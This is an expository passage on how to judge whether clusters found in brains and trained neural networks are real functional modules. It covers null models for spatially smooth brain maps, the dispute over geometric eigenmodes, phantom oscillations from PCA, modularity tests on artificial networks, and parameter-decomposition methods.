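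Two neurons can only form a synapse if they meet. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's partners with two control groups from the same region:

- neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse from it
- neurons whose dendrites never came that close

Pairs of neurons connected by a synapse had the most similar responses, followed by pairs that came close without connecting, and then pairs that never came close. This was true within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. Axons therefore tend to grow, or survive, near neurons with similar responses, and then preferentially form synapses with the most similar of the neurons they meet. Most encounters still do not produce a synapse. Within the primary visual cortex, there was about one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres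 that an axon and a dendrite ran close together.

Axons ran farther near neurons whose preferred features and visual field locations were similar to those of their own neurons. Among the neurons an axon met, only similar features made a synapse more likely. Similar location in the visual field made no difference or, within the primary visual cortex, made a synapse slightly less likely.

These are averages over thousands of pairs, and the effect on a single connection can be small. The paper reports a correlation of 0.032 between response similarity and synapse size, a rough measure of strength. Across 6,608 pairs, a correlation that weak would have a p-value of about 0.009, but the paper reports 4 × 10⁻²¹, which implies a correlation of about 0.115. Even the larger correlation would account for only 1.3% of the variation in synapse size. Given two connected pairs chosen at random, the pair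 with more similar responses would have the larger synapse about 54% of the time.

Earlier studies had found that connected neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex prefer edges of similar orientation. Ding and colleagues saw the same similarity, but the unconnected neighbours were just as similar, probably because this patch of cortex has a general bias towards certain orientations. Without this control, they would have attributed the similarity to the synapses. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later examined 706 connected pairs in the same layers of the same mouse and compared the images that excite each neuron most. By this richer measure, connected pairs were more alike than unconnected neighbours, so the result depends on the measure of similarity.

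If neuron A connects to B and C, and both resemble A, then B and C should resemble each other to some extent. Ding and colleagues calculated how similar this would make them and found that neurons sharing an input were even more similar in three of the four types of projection. This suggests that a neuron's targets form functional groups, although the experiment didn't test whether such a group has a distinct job.

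### Why nearby points inflate significance

Many brain studies work at a much larger scale than single neurons, using brain maps that assign a number to each place on the cortex, such as its thickness or its activity during a task. A brain map is therefore a graph signal, with places as nodes, and it is nearly always smooth. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* gives a biological reason, that gene expression changes gradually across the cortex, and a technical one, that most imaging methods blur the data during processing. As a result, places within tens of millimetres of each other tend to have similar values, which is known as spatial autocorrelation.

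Autocorrelation makes unrelated maps look related. If two maps each vary gradually from the front of the brain to the back for unrelated reasons, they will have a strong positive or negative correlation. Measuring them at 30,000 points instead of 30 adds almost no independent evidence, but a standard test treats every point as an independent observation.

Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020) measured this error in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*. They generated random maps as smooth as a real map of an MRI signal that partly reflects myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. When they compared pairs of these random maps at 29,696 points, 91% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. With that many points, the test counts any correlation stronger than about 0.011 as significant, and the correlation between two smooth maps is rarely weaker than that.

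Their random maps are null models for the map they imitate. The method has four steps:

1. Shuffle the map's values among all the places, which destroys any pattern.
2. Replace each value with a weighted average of the values at the k nearest places, giving closer places more weight.
3. Measure how the differences between pairs of places grow with distance, and rescale the map so that this curve matches the original's as closely as possible.
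4. Repeat the smoothing for several values of k and keep the best match.

The rescaling in the third step also adds some random noise. The second step is a low-pass filter, so the method in effect checks a result against filtered noise. The method assumes that the values follow a normal distribution and that the map is equally smooth everywhere.

Burt and colleagues then repeated some earlier analyses with these null maps. In one, the main pattern of gene expression across 180 cortical regions followed distance from the primary visual area, with a correlation of −0.43. The standard test gives p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, but testing against equally smooth random maps gives p = 0.25. About nine independent data points with the same correlation would also give a two-sided p-value of 0.25, so the 180 regions provided roughly as much evidence as nine independent ones. Another finding, that the myelin-related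 signal is higher in sensory networks than in association networks, remained significant, though its p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.01.

Researchers often interpret a brain map by finding the genes whose expression best matches it and looking up what those genes do. The same problem affected this method. Burt and colleagues found that smoothness alone can make biological functions appear significant. The method can therefore give a random map a plausible description, much as a language model can usually produce a description for a group of neurons.

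Markello and Misic (2021) compared ten published null models. They generated pairs of artificial maps with known relationships and varied the smoothness from none to very high (*Simulated data analyses*). Null models that did not account for smoothness consistently gave too many false positives. Those that preserved it gave fewer, but still too many, and their performance varied between analyses. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a later benchmark for a software toolbox, uses the same approach. It draws each pair of maps independently, so any significant correlation between them is a false positive.

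### Connectome harmonics

In 2016, Atasoy, Donnelly and Pearson proposed describing brain activity by the Laplacian eigenvectors of the human connectome, which they called connectome harmonics. *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness* uses their method. The graph's nodes are points on the cortical surface, and its edges join neighbouring points and distant points connected by nerve fibres. These fibre connections are estimated with a type of MRI that follows the movement of water along the fibres. The harmonics are the eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2)LD^(−1/2). The graph Fourier transform then expresses cortical activity at each moment as a weighted sum of harmonics, from smooth to rough.

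Preti and Van De Ville (2019) used the same idea to measure how closely activity in each region follows the wiring. They split the activity into low and high harmonics, with the boundary set so that each part has half the total energy. For each region, their structural-decoupling index is the size of the high part divided by the size of the low part. A low value means the region's activity mostly varies smoothly over the connectome. They found low values in sensory regions and high values in regions involved in more complex cognition.

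A region's position in the graph also affects this ratio. For example, suppose activity is 1 on one of the two joined triangles and −1 on the other. If only the two lowest eigenvectors of the plain Laplacian count as smooth, the ratio is 0.10 at node 1 but 0.61 at node 3, which has the edge to the other triangle. Both nodes have the same activity as the rest of their group, but the smooth pattern is closer to zero at the border, which leaves a larger remainder there. Differences between regions are therefore more meaningful if they exceed those in randomised activity on the same graph.

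It is also unclear how much a low harmonic reflects the details of the wiring. *Eigenmode-based approach reveals a decline in brain structure–function liberality* reports that the smoothest patterns of the connectome run along a few broad axes, such as front to back, left to right, and centre to edge. Any graph on the cortex with mostly short edges would probably have similar patterns, regardless of its long connections.

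### The dispute over the brain's shape

In *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023) argued that one can do without the connectome. They calculated eigenvectors from the shape of the cortical surface alone, using the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the counterpart of the Laplacian for a continuous curved surface. The resulting patterns, which they call geometric eigenmodes, range from long waves to short ones.

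The study tested how well the first 200 modes could rebuild brain scans of 255 people, both at rest and in 47 comparisons between task conditions. Accuracy was the correlation between the real and rebuilt data after averaging within each of 180 regions per hemisphere. It was at least 0.38 with ten modes and reached 0.80 with about 100. Those 100 modes have wavelengths of about 40 millimetres or longer. Removing the 50 modes with the longest wavelengths reduced accuracy by 40–60%, while removing the 50 with the shortest reduced it by 2–4%.

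Pang and colleagues compared the geometric modes with harmonics of a measured connectome and of an artificial one, whose connections they placed at random with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. The geometric modes were the most accurate overall, the artificial connectome's harmonics were nearly as accurate, and the measured connectome's were the least accurate. They concluded that brain activity supports a theory that treats the cortex as a continuous sheet through which waves spread, and that the brain's shape may be "a more fundamental constraint on dynamics than complex interregional connectivity".

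Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, questioned whether the result depends on the brain's particular shape. They projected seven of the activity maps onto a sphere, rotated them at random and projected them back, which puts the activity in the wrong places. The geometric modes rebuilt the rotated maps about as well as the real ones, and so did the connectome's harmonics. The researchers also calculated modes for a plain sphere and for 100 random lumpy shapes, and these rebuilt the real maps about as well as the cortex's own modes did. They also pointed out that cutting nerve fibres changes brain function but leaves the shape of the cortex intact.

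In *Reply to: Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, Pang and colleagues argued that rotation is the wrong test because it moves strength between modes of similar wavelength but hardly changes the total at each wavelength, and accuracy depends on those totals. They also noted that the cortex is roughly a sphere at large scales, so a sphere's modes should do well. With null maps made by the method of Burt and colleagues, the geometric modes rebuilt the real maps better than they rebuilt the null maps. Modes from the shapes of an armadillo, a horse and a dragon did worse than those from the cortex.

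The rotation argument explains the critics' result but also supports their main point. If accuracy hardly changes when the activity moves to the wrong place, then high accuracy isn't evidence that the modes predict where activity occurs. The test with null maps is better, but those maps match the original's smoothness mainly at short distances, so the real maps may fit better just because they vary more at long wavelengths. The horse and the dragon have legs and spikes that produce many short-wave patterns, so their failure shows that a basis needs long waves, not that it needs the folds of a human brain.

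A calculation with artificial data shows how little the choice of smooth basis can matter. Take a random walk along a line of 100 points, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. Neighbouring values are similar, but the data contain no regions or waves. The best set of three patterns captures on average 83% of a walk's variation around its mean. A straight line, a parabola and a cubic curve, which have no connection to how the data arose, capture 81%. Three patterns of random noise, which are not smooth, would capture about 3%.

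This makes the small differences between bases hard to interpret, and the connectome's poor result turned out to depend on how researchers had mapped it. Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024), in *Eigenmodes of the brain*, mapped new connectomes for the same people. They kept the strength of each connection, whereas Pang and colleagues had recorded only whether a connection was present. They also corrected a known bias that makes fibres appear to end too often on the ridges of the cortex. The scores below average the accuracy over the number of modes used:

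| Source of the patterns | Activity at rest | Activity during tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the cortex | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Connectome as Pang and colleagues mapped it | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Connectome as Mansour L. and colleagues mapped it | 74.8% | 84.0% |

The new harmonics also looked more like the geometric modes, which is unsurprising because places close together tend to have stronger connections. Mansour L. and colleagues still found that the connectome captured some variation in activity that the shape did not, and that both long and short connections contributed to this.

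The claim that shape constrains activity more than wiring does is therefore not well supported. Some of Pang and colleagues' other findings are better supported. In 10,000 activity maps from other experiments, much of the variation was in waves longer than about 60 millimetres, and they used artificial data to check that the blurring in standard processing could not account for this. Geometric modes are also convenient because researchers can calculate them from an ordinary scan without reconstructing any fibres.

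### Waves that no process produced

Principal component analysis (PCA) can make smooth data look even more organised, and researchers often interpret its components as brain processes. Shinn (2023) showed that the components of smooth data tend to be waves even when the data contain no oscillation, and called these waves phantom oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that PCA optimises a particular statistical property, which needn't lead to the most intuitive explanation of the data.

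The random walks are an example. With each walk's mean removed, their covariance matrix is exactly the inverse of the chain's Laplacian, leaving aside the constant pattern. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, which are cosine waves. The first three components are half a wave, a full wave and one and a half waves, and they capture about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variation. Those figures would impress most readers of a paper, and a plot of the first component against the second shows a neat curve, even though every step of every walk was random.

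Shinn identified a second cause, a pattern that appears at different positions or times. For example, each observation of a ring of places might be a single bump of activity, several places wide, at a random position. The similarity between two places then depends only on the distance between them, so PCA returns sine and cosine waves around the ring, even though no observation contains a repeating wave.

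Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem. Components calculated from half of the random walks fit the other half just as well, because both halves are equally smooth. A better check is to generate data with the same smoothness but no waves, apply PCA, and see whether the components look any different from those of the real data.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Artificial networks avoid the worm's most serious difficulty, because every weight and its sign are known and signals can't travel by routes outside the architecture. Researchers can also repeat the experiment of Randi and colleagues on any unit of a model by changing its activation and recording the effects elsewhere. They still need to do this, because weights alone don't determine which effects occur. Some large weights connect features that are never active together, and attention changes the routes between tokens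 with every input.

To compare an artificial network directly with the mouse brain, Ding and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which units feed back to each other, to classify images using 1,000 hidden units. After training, units with similar responses were more likely to have strong connections, as in the mouse. Removing connections between similar units reduced accuracy more than removing equally strong connections at random. The removal experiment provides causal evidence that was not available for the mouse, though only from a small network on a simple task. It doesn't show that similarity came first, since a strong positive connection also makes two units respond similarly.

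In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with neurons it could easily have reached, and found that a whole neighbourhood can share a property. A similar control can be used in language models, where the neighbourhood might be a layer or a topic. For example, neurons in a group may all respond to mathematical text, but so may most other neurons that matter on the same prompts. The comparison neurons should therefore come from the same layers and have similar overall importance.

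Spatial autocorrelation doesn't arise among the neurons of an ordinary MLP layer, because their order is arbitrary. But training a topographic network makes neighbouring units on its sheet alike, so two maps can resemble each other by chance, as brain maps can. The similarity of 0.79 that Deb and colleagues reported between the face and body maps is therefore best judged against random maps that are equally smooth.

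Tokens, unlike neurons, have an order. A feature for legal language may stay active for a whole paragraph, so successive tokens are not independent observations. Suppose two unrelated features each have a correlation of 0.9 between their activations on one token and the next, and this correlation fades steadily over longer gaps. In a test of whether the two features vary together, 1,000 tokens are then equivalent to only about 105 independent ones. A standard test at the 5% level would find a significant correlation between such features more than half the time. A better null model than shuffling tokens is to shift one feature's activations along the text by a random amount, which preserves their smoothness but removes their alignment with the other feature's activations. Shilov and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only the last token of each prompt.

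Layers also have an order. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream usually changes gradually with depth, and groups that span adjacent layers may partly reflect this continuity. A network's weights, saved at every training step, are ordered too, and applying PCA to them will produce smooth curves even if the weights follow a random walk.

Phantom waves can also arise from concepts that have a natural order. Suppose the similarity between a model's representations of two days of the week depends only on how far apart the days are, with closer days more similar. PCA will then place the seven days evenly around a circle, whether or not the model uses the circle in its calculations. Feucht and colleagues found such an unused circle in Llama-3.1-8B.

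## Whether a group is a computational module

Anyone who finds a cluster in a trained network and calls it a module is relying on four claims:

1. The network has parts that do separable jobs.
2. Units in the same part are closer on the chosen graph than units in different parts.
3. The algorithm recovers those parts from the graph.
4. A group that beats a null model is one of those parts.

The four claims need separate evidence. The first could be true of a network while the second is false, for example if the network has parts but its wiring doesn't reflect them.

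### Whether networks have separable parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separable parts without clustering. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask's training objective rewards good performance on one subtask and penalises each weight kept. The remaining weights are the candidate for the part of the network that does the subtask.

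They masked weights instead of units because several computations can share a unit. Two computations may pass through the same unit but use different weights into and out of it, so they can have separate sets of weights even though no division of the units separates them.

In one experiment, a network either added or multiplied two numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the network had specialised to some extent. In another, the network had to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. It could have learned addition once and used the same weights for both sums, but it learned addition twice:

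| Weights kept (feedforward network) | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those selected for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would give 1%. The 100% in the second row could partly be due to the mask, because a learned mask can find a high-performing subnetwork even in a network with random weights, as Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. The last row is the best evidence because the leftover weights calculated c + d even though nobody trained them to do so.

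This supports the claim that networks have separable parts, but the boundaries are not where a person might put them. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Larger models may share more, since Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months and hours. Image classifiers also show evidence of separate parts. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that only one CIFAR-10 class needed, accuracy fell sharply for that class and hardly at all for the others. Without its aeroplane weights, the network mistook planes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

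The evidence is much less favourable to parts that are disjoint sets of units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple components and finds that most components in the attention layers it examines span several heads. In one layer, two components make the model attend to recent tokens. They matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and each works in several of the layer's six heads. Removing the first greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other components of the same weight matrix had little effect. Since the heads share many such components, sorting the heads into separate groups would not isolate this behaviour. Letting groups overlap or using weights as nodes avoids the problem, but Leiden and ordinary spectral clustering do neither.

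### Whether units with the same job are close together

Béna and Goodman built a network in which wiring should be a good guide to function. It has two halves of 100 neurons, and each half receives its own handwritten digit. The network must output one of the two digits, depending on whether both are odd, both are even, or one is odd and the other even. Each half can therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half a single bit for whether that digit is odd or even.

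Within each half, every neuron has a connection to every other. Between the halves, only a fraction p of the possible connections exists. The modularity score of the division into halves is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

which is 0 when p is 1 and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They passed each half's activity through a bottleneck of five neurons and retrained only that half's final readout to recognise one digit or the other. They learned a weight mask for each digit and counted how many of the selected weights were in each half. They also checked whether a half's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

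At Q = 0.35, which many researchers would accept as a sign of groups, the halves showed little or no specialisation on any measure. The readout and activity measures began to rise only above 0.49. The mask measure rose earlier, but only slightly until about 0.4. At Q = 0.49 there are still about 100 connections in each direction to carry one bit, which may be why the halves remained entangled. A clustering algorithm would easily divide this network into its two halves, but it would be wrong to conclude that each half handles one digit.

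The score counts connections and ignores their strength, so a graph based on weights or activity might have looked less modular. The follow-up by Béna and Goodman (2025), *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, provides a stronger reply. With 25 neurons in each half, specialisation was again weak even above Q = 0.4, but the halves specialised more when they had separate inputs, when the two digits were statistically independent, and when neurons or connections were scarce. If both halves received both digits, they specialised once each was too small to recognise both. Wiring is therefore a better guide to specialisation in a network that is short of capacity and has unrelated subtasks. Language models are probably short of capacity in places, but the subtasks of predicting text are usually related.

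Forcing the wiring to be modular doesn't reliably help either. Rossigneux reports that enforcing clusterable weights lowers accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles.

Other graphs may reflect neurons' functions more closely than wiring does, but each needs its own evidence. Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by what drives them gives very different results from grouping them by what they affect, so the two graphs can't both reflect the same set of parts. Co-attribution has the best support so far, because ablation tests showed that many of the groups Shilov and colleagues built from it are necessary and sufficient for particular predictions within the layers they span.

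### Whether the algorithm finds parts that are known to exist

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical version powered the Atari games console. Its 3,510 transistors form larger parts, such as an arithmetic unit and registers that store numbers. Other researchers had reconstructed all of its wiring, and a simulation based on that wiring can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

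Jonas and Kording reproduce an earlier analysis that clustered the transistors in one region of the chip by how they connect. One cluster contained transistors that store the chip's state, two contained mostly inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa), and another controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These clusters reflect real differences between types of transistor, but they don't correspond to working parts, because a circuit such as an adder combines transistors with different roles, and transistors with the same role appear in many circuits. Methods that group neurons with similar connections, as Watanabe's did, could also find types of neuron rather than working parts.

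They also disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. For 1,565 of the transistors, this had no effect. For another 1,560, it stopped all three games from starting, and for the remaining 385, it stopped some games but not others. The transistors implement simple operations that happen to matter for one game and not another, so it would be misleading to call one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor".

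Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. Such repetition is hard to arrange in a brain but fairly easy in a language model, where researchers can choose thousands of prompts that depend on one behaviour. They can also disable a whole group at once, which is closer to removing an adder than to removing one of its transistors.

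Transformers with known circuits offer a more direct test. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and the Tracr compiler converts RASP programs into transformer weights. Compiled weights don't resemble those of trained models, so the InterpBench benchmark uses transformers trained to respond to interventions as the compiled ones do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists 86 programs in this benchmark and another 121 in a set written by GPT-4. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct or unique circuit for an ordinary trained transformer.

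Compiled models also show why matching a network's behaviour isn't enough to identify its parts. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two programs that detect the letter a followed by b. The first tests for both letters with a single rule, and the second checks separately for "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b". The compiled networks give identical outputs at every position on all 30 sequences of one to four letters, although the first has one part and the second has two.

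No one seems to have tested methods that search a whole network for clusters this way on compiled transformers. The closest tests use simpler networks. Like the first study by Watanabe and colleagues, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* recovered three planted networks, an easy case because the three share nothing. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) looks for parts that correspond to known sub-functions of a task. It removes unneeded connections, clusters the units within each layer, and merges clusters in neighbouring layers if they are strongly connected. Its rule for choosing the number of clusters fails when the right answer is one cluster or one cluster per unit, so the rule alone can't show that a layer has no groups.

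Results from related methods, which look for the circuit behind a chosen task, give some reason for caution. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared several of these methods on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must work out which of two named people a sentence should end with. Researchers had already identified the circuit for this task by hand. Different methods and settings found different incomplete sets of its attention heads. Clustering is harder because the behaviour to be explained isn't specified in advance.

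### Whether a group that beats a null model is a part

A null model can show that a graph has more structure than certain properties alone would produce, but a high score needn't come from a group that performs a function. Random graphs can have high modularity (Q), and networks that had memorised random labels for random noise were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. Researchers therefore often also check whether the groups match labels they already have, such as topics or skills.

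Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that labels can't play this role. Their best-known example is a network of 34 members of a karate club that split into two factions after a dispute. Papers on community detection routinely treat the factions as the correct answer. But the best fit of a standard stochastic block model divides the club into leaders, who have many connections, and followers, who have few. A version that allows for differences in the number of connections fits the factions better. Both divisions describe the club accurately. If the original study had recorded the club's officers instead of its factions, the same comparison would have favoured the standard model.

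A failure to match the labels is just as hard to interpret. Peel and colleagues give four possible reasons:

- The labels have nothing to do with the network's structure.
- The labels and the communities reflect different aspects of it.
- The network has no communities.
- The algorithm failed.

Most studies assume the last of these explanations. *Community detection in networks: Structural communities versus ground truth* (Hric, Darst and Fortunato, 2014) reports poor matches between communities and labelled groups for every method tested, but that result alone can't show which explanation is right. Nor can the mismatch between skill communities in Llama 2 and categories from cognitive science.

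Peel and colleagues also prove that a graph never has a unique correct division, because different processes, each with its own true groups, can produce the same graph. Under their "no free lunch" theorem, all algorithms are equally accurate on average across all possible community detection problems, so an algorithm that does better on some graphs must do worse on others.

These theorems are less damaging for neural networks than they sound. The average covers every conceivable problem, including many that no real network resembles, and Peel and colleagues say that one method can outperform others on a restricted class of problems. The result about unique divisions applies when a researcher has only the graph, but someone studying a neural network can also disable a group and observe the effect. Two divisions that fit the graph equally well will usually predict different effects. Both predictions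 may be correct, as they would be for the karate club's divisions by faction and by leadership, because one network can have more than one useful division.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid grouping units. It divides the weights themselves into components, looking for a set in which each input needs only a few. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a version called SPD that writes each weight matrix as a sum,

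W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_c'.

Each component c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in the incoming activations and adds a proportional amount of the direction u_c to the output.

A matrix has many such decompositions. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, can be split into one component each for the horizontal and vertical axes, or one for each diagonal. If every input lies along one of the two axes, each input needs only one component in the first decomposition but both in the second. The method would therefore select the first, based on how the network uses its weights on real inputs.

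To find out which components an input needs, SPD trains small additional networks to give each component an importance g between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. The training requires the model's output to stay the same under these random changes and penalises high values of g.

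The partial removals matter because components can cancel out. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. Both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removed them together. The retention test on Llama's neuron groups has this weakness, since it switches off all the other MLP neurons in the tested layers at once. Keeping random subsets of those neurons switched on would be a stricter test.

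SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two that its predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, struggled with. The predecessor also needed far more memory, because each of its components was as large as the whole network. The 2026 successor, VPD, also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose partial removal does the most damage, and trains against it. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in the text.

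VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use (counted slightly differently) stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This is an advantage over SAE and transcoder features because the list of nodes depends less on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

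However, the decomposition is far from complete. With every component fully on, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training compute. This figure falls to 27% with random partial removals, and to between 8% and 12% with only the important components switched on. A 20-step search for damaging combinations raised the divergence from the original predictions to 0.83, and a 160-step search raised it to 25, making the output useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they consider the present level too low.

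Parameter decomposition also has the grouping problem. Each component belongs to a single weight matrix, so a job that involves several matrices requires a group of components. In SPD's toy models, the right groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues merge components that tend to be important at the same token, aiming for the shortest overall description. They didn't tune the setting that controls how large the groups become. The procedure also doesn't group components that work together at different tokens, as the two sides of an attention computation often do. The researchers rarely used these groups, since many single components were already readable. Using the groups requires the same four claims as before, with pieces of weight matrices as the nodes. The first claim is built into the method, which assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every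 input.

### Five tests, in order of strength

The first four tests in the table below evaluate a particular group or division and are ordered from weakest to strongest. The fifth evaluates the method and is the only one with a known right answer.

| Test | What passing it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a matched null model | The score follows from properties that the null model keeps | The group may have no job |
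| Reappearing with new seeds and data | The group is an accident of one run or one sample | The method may cut a continuum in the same place every time |
| Predicting what happens on held-out inputs | Someone fitted the description to the examples | The group may respond to a pattern without affecting the output |
| Removal and retention, compared with random groups of equal size | Any similar set of units would have done as well | The group may be one piece of a larger part, or several parts |
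| Recovering a planted answer | The method fails even when clear parts exist | Trained networks may be organised differently |

The weight-shuffled networks of Filan and colleagues are an example of a matched null model. Comparing a network with its shuffled versions shows whether the arrangement of the weights affects the clustering, but not whether it matters for the task.

Stability is harder to check between separately trained networks than within one, because neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in the other. Researchers have to compare what the groups do instead, for example by checking whether each network has a small group that controls the word after "an".

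The researcher should write down beforehand which held-out inputs the group will matter on, and include inputs where a simpler explanation would lead to a different prediction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that circuits generalise poorly to examples chosen to break them. A random sample of ordinary text might contain few such cases.

Removal and retention together give the strongest evidence about a single group, but only if there are enough well-matched random groups for comparison. Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 random ones, which is reasonable for an overall statistic. But a meaningless group has a 5% chance of ranking first of 20, so about 50 of 1,000 meaningless groups would do so. A researcher using ranks to pick out one group from 1,000 would need about 20,000 random groups to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

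Removing a claimed multiplication group should also damage multiplication much more than other tasks of similar difficulty. A plain necessity test doesn't check for this, and half of the chip's transistors would pass one for Donkey Kong, since many are necessary for every game. A retention test is easier to pass when it keeps all the outgoing connections of the selected units instead of only the connections in the proposed circuit, because the units can then work through routes that the explanation leaves out. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits fail strict versions of these tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports its measures separately because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

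Checking whether the pipeline recovers a known structure would be the easiest of these tests to add. Researchers could apply the pipeline they used on Llama to transformers compiled from programs, then compare the groups it returns with the steps of each program. They should include programs whose steps share units, as well as networks with no separable parts, where the pipeline should find no groups.
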